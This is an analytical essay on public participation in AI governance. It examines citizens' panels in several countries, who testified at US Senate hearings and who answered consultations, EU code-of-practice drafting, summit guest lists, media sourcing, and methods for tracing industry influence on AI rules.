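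*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes recruitment for a Swiss assembly held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and 40 took part. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final panel, so the draw more than offset their higher share among volunteers. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered and 7% of the volunteers, and the draw raised their share only to 8%. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI, and they did not stratify the draw by familiarity.

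The gap was wider in Taiwan, where the government sent 200,000 text messages for an assembly in March 2024 and got 1,760 usable replies, less than 1%. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that 88% of participants had at least a college degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%, the share in the Taiwanese workforce. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, that the 447 people chosen mirrored the population in education and occupation, among other things.

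### What the panels recommended and who acted on it

The Swiss organisers let the 40 members choose their own questions. Over two weekends, members sorted their concerns into eight groups, cut these to five, and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. By the end they reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI. Two members of the national parliament spoke to them on the first day, but the final report mentions no promise by any authority to respond. It calls the proposals a working basis for further debate.

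An Irish jury considered a narrower subject, AI in healthcare. Its 24 members met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). They believed that AI should always work alongside humans. The organiser, IPPOSI, brings together patient groups, scientists and industry. An Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, though this does not answer the jury's recommendations (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In June 2026 the committee's vice chair was still pressing the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

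Belgium's government brought 60 people together for three weekends between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. It asked them how they saw AI's development in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They produced nine messages, including a call for an ambitious strategy for introducing AI. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, a firm that helped run the panel, describes the messages as a general direction rather than technical recommendations.

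The Belgian panel came too late to shape the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators had agreed in December 2023. The government acknowledged some distance between citizens' concerns and the act in the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*. The panel's official purpose was to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. At the last session, a foreign ministry representative guaranteed that the panel's messages would reach politicians, which is not a promise that politicians would answer them.

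Taiwan's assembly belonged to a series called Alignment Assemblies, which aim to keep the use of AI in line with people's interests. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the project in May 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organisation (the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*). At earlier workshops in the series, participants had asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that technology frees up (the ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*). The March 2024 assembly lasted one afternoon. Its 447 participants met online in 44 groups to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means keeping false or manipulated content from misleading people. Software timed the speakers and prompted quiet members to talk, and eight experts answered the groups' questions.

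Participedia, an online database of public participation, records that 436 people stayed to the end and completed both surveys. Their average quiz score rose from about 3.5 correct answers to 4.0, a modest gain that might partly come from seeing the same questions twice. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83% to 56%. Support for the other proposals moved by less than 10 percentage points. For example, 89% wanted platforms to detect AI-generated content, up 2.6 points. The number of people who thought AI had a good effect on their daily lives rose, as did the number who thought it had a bad effect.

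Taiwan's government followed up on 17 April by discussing the results with AI companies. *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, published by the ministry, lists Meta, Google and Microsoft among those invited. Tang told the companies what participants had agreed on and asked them to submit their language models to the ministry's evaluation centre. The ministry describes their reaction as positive. It also connects the assembly with a draft anti-fraud law that would require advertising platforms to keep out fraudulent advertisements and disclose deepfakes. To show that the assembly influenced the draft, an investigator would need to compare versions from before and after 23 March.

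The first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States had no government sponsor. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes how a research team brought together 40 adults from 21 states by video for eight days. The participants heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists, and considered AI systems that use search histories, health records, pictures of faces and administrative data. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". At the end, nearly all said they could explain to someone what AI is, but nobody seems to have tested this. Zhang recommended that federal agencies try the method.

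### From these panels to frontier AI

None of these panels had to decide whether a lab could release a particular model. The Stanford poll covered algorithms that make predictions about people, not generative AI. In Switzerland, 63% of questionnaire respondents worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its preamble, the assembly accordingly asks for limits on what AI may decide by itself, but none of its 20 proposals turns those limits into a rule for frontier models, such as a test they must pass before release.

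Some participants went beyond general values. In Taiwan, groups asked how the government could enforce fines against foreign companies, and whether a fine might be smaller than the profit from breaking the rule. They also asked how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech. These questions are good enough to have come from a legislative aide, and none of them requires knowing how a model works.

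It is less clear that participants weighed one aim against another. The fall in support for disclosing algorithms looks like a trade-off. Perhaps people learned that disclosure can help someone fool the system, but the ministry gives no reason for the fall. On responsibility, participants rated each statement separately, so they didn't have to choose between platforms and the government. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% must have agreed with both statements, though platforms and the government can hardly both have primary responsibility. A legislator therefore can't tell from these answers whom to put in charge.

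For frontier AI, panels may be most promising on questions of value. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that assemblies say in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. After an emergency, they could judge whether officials had acted legitimately. Xiyue would not ask an assembly to find out why a model failed, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details might be dangerous to share. In the earlier hospital example, a panel could decide how much weight to give deaths in a mass failure, while engineers estimated the risk.

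The same division could apply to thresholds, which are levels of risk or ability at which a lab must, for example, add safeguards or stop. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the views on thresholds gathered in 2024 from 166 experts and a public consultation. People who answer a consultation have usually volunteered and had no briefing. A mini-public could add the judgement of people who would not have replied.

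### Who briefs the panel, and whether opinions last

People new to a subject depend heavily on whoever explains it to them. In Taiwan, a university team wrote a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and seven outside experts advised on it. The Swiss organisers relied more on their own staff. A professor at the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, which partly covered Swiss AI projects, and spoke again the next day. The assembly later called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. The talks may not be the reason for the funding proposal, though, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly.

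The Belgian panel has drawn much harsher criticism. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, accuse its organisers of using citizens to make existing policy look democratic. Both observed the sessions, and they report that members got no briefing papers at the start, but did get demonstrations of 15 AI applications and a list of books and films that included a book by Microsoft's president. The speakers came largely from research, consulting and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. When members seemed too negative about AI, the organisers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

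Petit and Oleart also watched a moderator cut off a participant who had noticed that speakers on defence often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's actions against Palestinians. All this is good evidence that organisers could steer the panel, but weaker evidence that they changed its conclusions, because nobody ran a second panel with different speakers. Missions Publiques did give the panel an oversight committee. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* quotes one member calling the experience "highly educational and inspiring", but that could be true of a badly run panel too.

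Nobody has shown that the opinions formed at these events last. Taiwan's organisers took their second measurement right after the discussion, and the Swiss organisers took theirs at the end of the fourth day. Trust in the ministry that commissioned the Taiwanese event rose by 9 points, but participants may feel warmer towards their hosts just after a pleasant event than they will six months later. Surveying members and a control group again months later would help to separate learning from goodwill. Whether opinions last matters less for a single recommendation, just as a jury's verdict doesn't depend on whether the jurors still agree with it a year later. It matters more if officials cite the panel as proof of what an informed public thinks.

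### Whether a panel should have authority

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting mini-publics make decisions because the rest of the population would have to defer to them blindly. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," Lafont writes, as quoted by Petit and Oleart. Her objection resembles the one against deferring to technologists, since most people would have no part in the decision and could not vote the panel out. Petit and Oleart add that organisers who look for "everyday citizens" tend to push aside parties, unions and campaign groups, which have the staff and experience to continue campaigning after the panel ends.

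One reply is that a panel can advise an elected body without replacing it. The Irish committee that wants a citizens' assembly is made up of elected politicians, who could still reject the assembly's advice. Another is that the public can vote on the result, as happened when British Columbia put an assembly's plan for a new electoral system to a referendum. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps to design such assemblies, favours combining them with referendums where possible. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she also accepts that only public authorities can provide official standing, public money and a commitment to act.

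The opposite complaint about an advisory panel is that officials can ignore it. In Colorado, a policy working group later agreed unanimously on changes to the law that the Stanford participants had discussed. Its members included the president of the state's Chamber of Commerce, as The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports. Finding out whether the poll mattered would mean looking for it in the group's papers. A permanent assembly could at least keep asking what happened to its advice, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for one in Britain. But even a temporary assembly is slow and expensive, as DemocracyNext admits.

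Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, on how fast frontier AI should advance. They argue that the United States and China would both gain from a slower pace if each could trust the other to keep to it. They think inspectors hired by the labs cannot create that trust, so someone credible to all sides has to judge the evidence. Lafont's objection is stronger here because no world parliament exists to accept or reject the assembly's advice.

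Supporters also see selection by lot as protection against industry influence, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* makes this case for panels that would oversee very advanced AI. A lottery stops a lab from choosing the members, but a lab, or a ministry that wants investment, could still choose the question and the speakers.

### Telling a sound panel from a decorative one

A journalist or aide can check six things, mostly by reading the organisers' final report, the list of speakers and the government's reply.

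| What to check | Sound | Decorative |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A named body still has to make the decision | Officials have already decided, or the theme is too broad to affect any decision |
| Selection | Organisers publish the numbers invited, willing and seated, and compare the panel with the population | Organisers call the panel representative and give no figures |
| Briefing | People who disagree have checked it, and speakers state their employers and interests | The organiser or an interested company chooses the speakers alone |
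| Discussion | Members can ask for other experts and change the question | Moderators steer them away from awkward subjects |
| Measurement | Organisers publish all the before-and-after results, ideally with a control group | Organisers publish only how much members enjoyed it |
| Response | The authority answers each recommendation, with reasons, by a set date | An official thanks the members and promises to pass their views on |

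A panel can still be useful when the government rejects its recommendation. If the Swiss government explained that a tax on job-destroying AI would be impossible to calculate, the members, or a party that liked the idea, could dispute that explanation. The task row needs the most care, because an organiser can choose a question whose answer won't inconvenience anyone and still do well on the other five rows. The invitation letter usually contains the question, so a reporter can compare it with the decisions on the government's timetable before the panel meets.

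## Counting who takes part in hearings, consultations and summits

Few decisions about AI reach a citizens' panel. Officials more often hold a hearing, ask for written comments or convene a summit, and the participants are people they invited or people who had time to volunteer. Public records name many of these participants, so an aide or reporter can count them in five steps.

1. Fix the process and its dates. Decide at the start whether private meetings and side events belong to it, because officials may hold the open sessions in public and settle the text elsewhere.
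2. List everyone who took part, using transcripts, published submissions or guest lists. Record how many names are missing.
3. Classify each participant by interest, meaning what they or their employer could gain or lose from the outcome. Write rules for the hard cases before counting, such as the professor who owns a start-up or the engineer who has just resigned.
4. Note who chose the participants, who wrote the questions, and what each kind of participant could do. Speaking for ten minutes and clicking on a poll are both "taking part".
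5. Compare the result with a standard stated in advance. It could be the organiser's own promise, or a rule such as "no more than half the witnesses come from the industry that the law would regulate".

### Six Senate hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes all 15 hours of testimony. The text gives the industry's share as "ten of sixteen participants", but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, matching the total in the method section. The appendix labels each witness, so anyone can recount them. Each row below adds people to the row above.

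| Who counts as industry | Whom this adds | Total | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of frontier labs | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 2 | 10% |
| Everyone whose only label is "Tech Industry" | Executives from IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and three smaller AI companies | 8 | 38% |
| Everyone with that label among others | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell | 11 | 52% |
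| Everyone whose label mentions past work in the industry | Helen Toner, William Saunders | 13 | 62% |
| A former employee whose label omits it | David Evan Harris, once of Meta | 14 | 67% |

Under the rule that no more than half the witnesses should come from the industry, the hearings pass if the industry's share is 38% and fail if it is 52%. The share depends on whether three witnesses who had worked both in research and for companies are counted as industry.

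The wider counts are also harder to interpret, because how to classify a witness depends on the question. Saunders had resigned from OpenAI, and Toner had sat on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. Both came to the last hearing, on "insiders' perspectives", to criticise the labs, so they should be left out of a count of witnesses who would profit from a weak law. A count of witnesses who had never worked in the industry should also exclude them, along with Altman, which leaves seven: three professors, three representatives of media companies and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

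None of the 21 witnesses counts as an ordinary member of the public, whichever rule is used to classify them. Organised civil society had at most one witness, Harris, who advised a Californian initiative on technology and democracy.

Adding up six hearings also hides differences between them. At the first, on rules for AI, all three witnesses were labeled as industry. At the fourth, on journalism, none were, and three of the four spoke for media businesses that wanted AI companies to pay for news. At the fifth, on election deepfakes, three of the four ran small AI companies. The label "tech industry" can cover people on opposite sides, since a business that sells deepfake detectors would gain from a law requiring detection, while a lab might oppose it.

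The subcommittee's leaders chose the witnesses. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the series by saying it should demystify the technology and hold it accountable, to avoid past mistakes. That is a reason to call company executives, since senators can hardly question a company that has no one at the hearing. It is a weaker reason to leave out people who were refused a job or a loan by an AI system.

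Leach also read the testimony for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared, and describes three:

- AI will bring great benefits. Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, and added that current systems could not. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among its "enormously productive uses".
- AI is inevitable. Nvidia's William Dally said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."
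- AI is a contest between nations. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against China's approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

Leach argues that the senators took up these ideas from the industry's representatives. The order of the quotations fits that argument only for the idea about benefits. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified, and Coons spoke about China eleven months before Gupta. The senators may have picked up both ideas from the industry elsewhere, or they may have already held them.

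Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same three assumptions. The study gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often speakers raised or disputed each idea. Leach was also looking for framings that the industry dominated, which makes others easier to overlook. The assumptions also didn't stop the subcommittee's leaders from proposing strict rules. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan to require licences for developers of the most advanced models.

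### Consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia

Anyone can answer a written consultation, but officials decide who hears about it, how long it stays open and which questions it includes. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the responses to three consultations into groups.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open-weight models | A national AI roadmap |
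| Open | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies and trade bodies | 136 (30%) | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit groups | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |

The Australian percentages are based only on the 447 public submissions. If companies wrote all 63 confidential ones, the business share would be 39% instead of 30%. Aaronson and Moreno's text gives trade associations 14.3% of Australian submissions, but their table lists 30 of 447, or 6.7%. The table's figure is safer to use because its groups add up to 447.

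The row for individuals is the most misleading. Colombia's ministry designed its form for individuals and asked them which sector they worked in, so a lecturer who replied on her own behalf probably counts as "academia". The American figures would count her as an individual if she signed only her own name. The gap between 74% and 1% may therefore reflect how respondents were classified as much as who responded. Even so, nearly 80% of the Colombian respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, so they were not representative of the Colombian public.

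Few people heard about any of the three consultations. In Washington, the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was responsible for the consultation, announced it at think tanks, and the agency published a notice in the government's official journal. People who found it faced nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had advertised the consultation on its website and its Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts, and had invited other state bodies to take part. It had already consulted academics and business leaders.

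Australia tried hardest to involve people, keeping its consultation open for nine weeks and holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall. Attendance at these events totalled 549, more than the number of written submissions. The government did not publish the participants' details, so outsiders cannot classify them. At the time, a royal commission was reporting on Robodebt, a scheme that had used an algorithm to demand money unlawfully from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people keener to respond.

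The governments also differed in how they responded to the comments. Australia published an interim response that linked concerns to measures, such as a temporary group of expert advisers, and answered some submissions individually, including one from an anonymous member of the public. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry said its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but Aaronson and Moreno found the draft's structure and content unchanged and no changes marked as coming from the public. In the United States, six days before the deadline for comments, the agency's head said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". Its report in July mentioned the consultation but, on Aaronson and Moreno's reading, did not show what difference the comments had made.

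So the country with the highest share of individual comments gave those individuals one of the poorest replies. A large number of comments from ordinary people shows that they could write in, but not that they chose the question, understood the material or changed the text. Only a comparison of drafts can establish whether the text changed because of them. The comments don't measure public opinion either. Anonymous Americans strongly favoured open models, but people who already cared about open models were the most likely to reply.

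Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its drafting was more open by headcount than any of the three consultations. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the work in September 2024, and Euronews (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants could give feedback through plenary sessions and workshops. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

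Participants did not all have the same access. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting through interviews and lobbying papers and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the investigation found that civil society groups and smaller participants could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. A participant who responded only with emojis and a lab's lawyer who discussed the wording with the experts count equally towards the 1,000.

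Complaints continued until the end of the drafting. The European Writers' Council, which had taken part in the procedure, called it flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two campaign groups had also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

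Most of these critics wanted a stricter code, and their complaints alone don't show that the process was unequal. But part of the inequality was official policy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting role. One practical reason is that a voluntary code achieves little if the providers won't sign it. By March 2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. Because the code needs their signatures, labs can also bargain by threatening not to sign, which a writers' association can't do.

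Other participants praised the process for including so many people. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some of them still found the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. A charity with one policy officer could be listed as a participant throughout and still not have time to read each draft. For a process like this, an investigator should count participants separately at each level of access: those who could vote in a poll, those who sent written comments, those who met the experts, and those who saw the text in the final weeks.

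### Who gets into a summit

Governments hold summits on AI to agree on declarations, and the host decides whom to invite. Britain held the first of the current series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The published guest list had about 40 companies and industry bodies, and slightly more names under "academia and civil society". The second category combines university departments and large research institutes with groups that campaign for the people AI affects. An investigator who counts these separately will find far fewer campaign groups, so the similar totals make the summit look more balanced than it was. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British trade unions, was not on the list. It joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most.

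The British government wanted a small meeting about the risks of frontier AI, attended by people who had already thought about them, and it arranged other discussions beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society. The small size probably made it easier for 28 countries, including China and the United States, to agree on a text. The subject also determined much of the guest list, because a summit on the automated dismissal of workers would have needed different experts.

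India took a different approach at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It presented the event as the first of the series in the Global South, gave it the themes of people, planet and progress, and added a large public exhibition. More people attended, but exhibition visitors didn't help write the declaration. Visitors, panel speakers, guests at the leaders' sessions and the diplomats who negotiated the text therefore need separate counts. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues in a commentary on the Delhi Declaration that grassroots groups still need to become key agents in the policy process. The declaration is also voluntary, like the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026.

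### Whom the news quotes

Most people never attend a hearing or summit. They follow the debate through the news instead, so researchers have counted whom journalists quote about AI. Their results vary widely depending on what they count.

Barakat (2024) reports one of the highest figures for industry representation in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only one newspaper, the *New York Times*, from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted in the newspaper's AI coverage, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone mentioned, 61% did, and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to use "experts" for people inside the industry, and once called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

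*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,000 articles in which no civil society voice was among the 25 most-quoted people or organisations. A ranking like this favours famous people. If journalists quoted a hundred campaigners once each, none would make the list, although together they might be quoted more often than Sam Altman.

The communications firm CARMA has the largest and most recent counts. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from 2025 and reports that chief executives made up 43% of "all top commentator groups". Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports from the same research that chief executives featured in just over one article in ten. Both figures can be correct if many articles quote nobody from the groups that CARMA ranks, but the first does not mean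 that 43% of AI stories quote a chief executive.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in 6,006 articles in the first half of 2026. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, who rated chief executives among the least trusted sources of information on AI and academics the most trusted. Being quoted often evidently doesn't make executives persuasive, but they can still influence which subjects people hear about.

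*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that method matters. The study analysed eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022, once with trained human coders and once with software.

| Share of voices | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
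| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians and government | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI, which was usually the journalist writing the article. The software counted named people and bodies that were the subject of a sentence. A sentence such as "Congress returns on Monday" would add to the political total even though nobody in Congress had said anything about AI. Zai and colleagues conclude that the software overestimated politicians and underestimated journalists. If journalists are excluded from the coders' count, scientists make up about 31% of the remaining voices and business about 36%, well below the 67% that Barakat found for the technology industry. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since all of these articles appeared before ChatGPT's release.

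Coverage that quotes many executives is not necessarily flattering. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American dailies and found their tone mostly cautious, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products. A reporter checking a newspaper's coverage could therefore count the articles that quote nobody outside the industry, as well as measure the industry's share of all quotations.

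## Tracing whose views change the rules

Counts of witnesses and respondents show who had a chance to speak, but not whose views changed a rule. An executive who testifies for three hours may have less effect than a lawyer who emails four words to the right official. Tracing that effect takes different evidence, which most studies of industry influence on AI policy don't provide.

### Presence, influence and capture

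Suppose a bill gives labs three days to report a serious incident with a model. The committee's chair meets a lobbyist from one of the labs, and the committee then extends the deadline to fifteen days. The meeting proves that the lab was present. To establish that the lab had influence, an investigator has to show that the committee would have chosen a shorter deadline without the lobbying. To establish capture, the investigator also needs a reason to think that the fifteen-day deadline leaves people worse off.

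| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Witness lists, published comments, meeting registers, lobbying reports | A company's total spending, with no sign of which rule it concerned |
| Influence | Dated drafts, the requests people made between them, and a reason to think the text would otherwise have stayed the same | A meeting followed by an amendment that the company liked |
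| Capture | Proof of influence, plus a standard for the public interest that the investigator stated in advance | A rule that companies praise or campaigners dislike |

Attendance doesn't show whether a company influenced the rules, because a company can attend every hearing and still lose. It can also have influence without being present. A legislator who expects an expensive campaign against her may drop a clause before any lobbyist asks, and the meeting register will have no record of it.

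### Evidence in public comments

American agencies must generally invite comments on proposed rules and consider those comments before issuing final ones. A well-resourced company could exploit this by sending an agency so much technical material that no one else can match or check it, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. If AI companies were doing this, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters'.

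In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on 40 federal dockets. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. All 40 concerned AI and had led to some official response, such as a report or guidance. They had drawn 13,698 comments, which the researchers filtered down to 2,664. The researchers then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand.

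Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about 4.0 sources. The last column is that number multiplied by each group's relative rate.

| Who commented | Rate compared with businesses | Sources per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
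| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The gap was wider for academic research. Civil society organisations cited more than three times as many research articles as businesses did, and universities about eight times as many. An official who read only these comments would find more documented evidence per page from universities and civil society organisations than from businesses. That counts against the idea that businesses capture agencies through comments alone, but they may still influence them in other ways. Tran and colleagues point out that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

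Comparing comments of equal length also leaves some things out. In the researchers' model, doubling the length of a comment goes with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company that wrote twice as much as a charity would cite about as many sources. Businesses also sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as companies did, so companies may be leaving the citations to their associations. And a lab can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, so a citation count can miss what only the lab knows.

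Some organisations mostly cite themselves. Only 38 commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and they included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. To judge whether a comment widens the evidence, officials should check who wrote its sources, regardless of who sent the comment.

The researchers removed 10,452 comments, 76% of the total, for being under two pages long, and individuals had written at least 8,327 of those. Earlier research suggests that short comments seldom contain much substance, so the filter is reasonable in a study of citations. But the individuals who remain were persistent enough to write two pages or more, and they probably cite more than individuals in general, so even the low figure of 2.5 sources may be too high.

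The researchers also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns. Two of these came from an animation artist and the owner of a small business serving entertainment companies, who both complained that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. The second letter adds no new sources, but an agency can learn from it that another person has the same problem. The 2,664 comments are therefore a poor basis for a reporter to estimate what share of the people who wrote in were companies.

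Tran and colleagues could not test influence, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Early studies of other federal rules found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that it did. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A citation in the explanation of a final rule is therefore evidence that someone read the comment, but not that the comment changed the rule.

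### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Much lobbying takes place at dinners and in private meetings, so it doesn't appear in any docket. To learn about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four were European, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

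Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned the social and intellectual status of technology executives, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

The interviewees described several ways companies set the agenda. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. They published their own safety policies, which officials could then adopt as the starting point for a law. They also drew discussions into what the former congressional staffer called the "technical weeds", where companies have the best data and legislators are likely to lose an argument. A European expert thought the period before anyone drafts a law might matter most,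 because the first draft determines what people argue about later.

That account is relevant to the claim that AI is too complex for outsiders, because a debate about AI can become technical when somebody steers it towards technical questions. Fifteen experts thought agenda-setting mattered, but that number does not measure how often companies attempted it or how often it worked. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which were most relevant, which may have prompted some answers.

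Most interviewees did not believe companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older theory of capture, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation is for. They named 14 goals between them, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. They would therefore probably disagree about which laws count as capture.

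The interviews are now useful mainly as history. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they looked for harmful influence, leaving aside cases where companies' involvement improved a policy. Experts in only four interviews considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time. Another correctly expected them to become one, as the campaign spending of 2026 showed.

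### Capture in 100 news articles

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to hype and bribery, and two researchers independently labelled each of 100 articles. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 249 instances.

The labels depended heavily on who was reading. At first, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as a paragraph that one reader missed, but a different pair might have agreed on a different list.

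The choice of articles also affected the results. The researchers drew 25 articles from a collection they had built by sharing reports relevant to capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three AI summits. They found lobbying in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and officials moving to or from industry jobs in 24% and 5%. The combined lobbying rate of 12% is correct for all 100 articles but doesn't represent either group.

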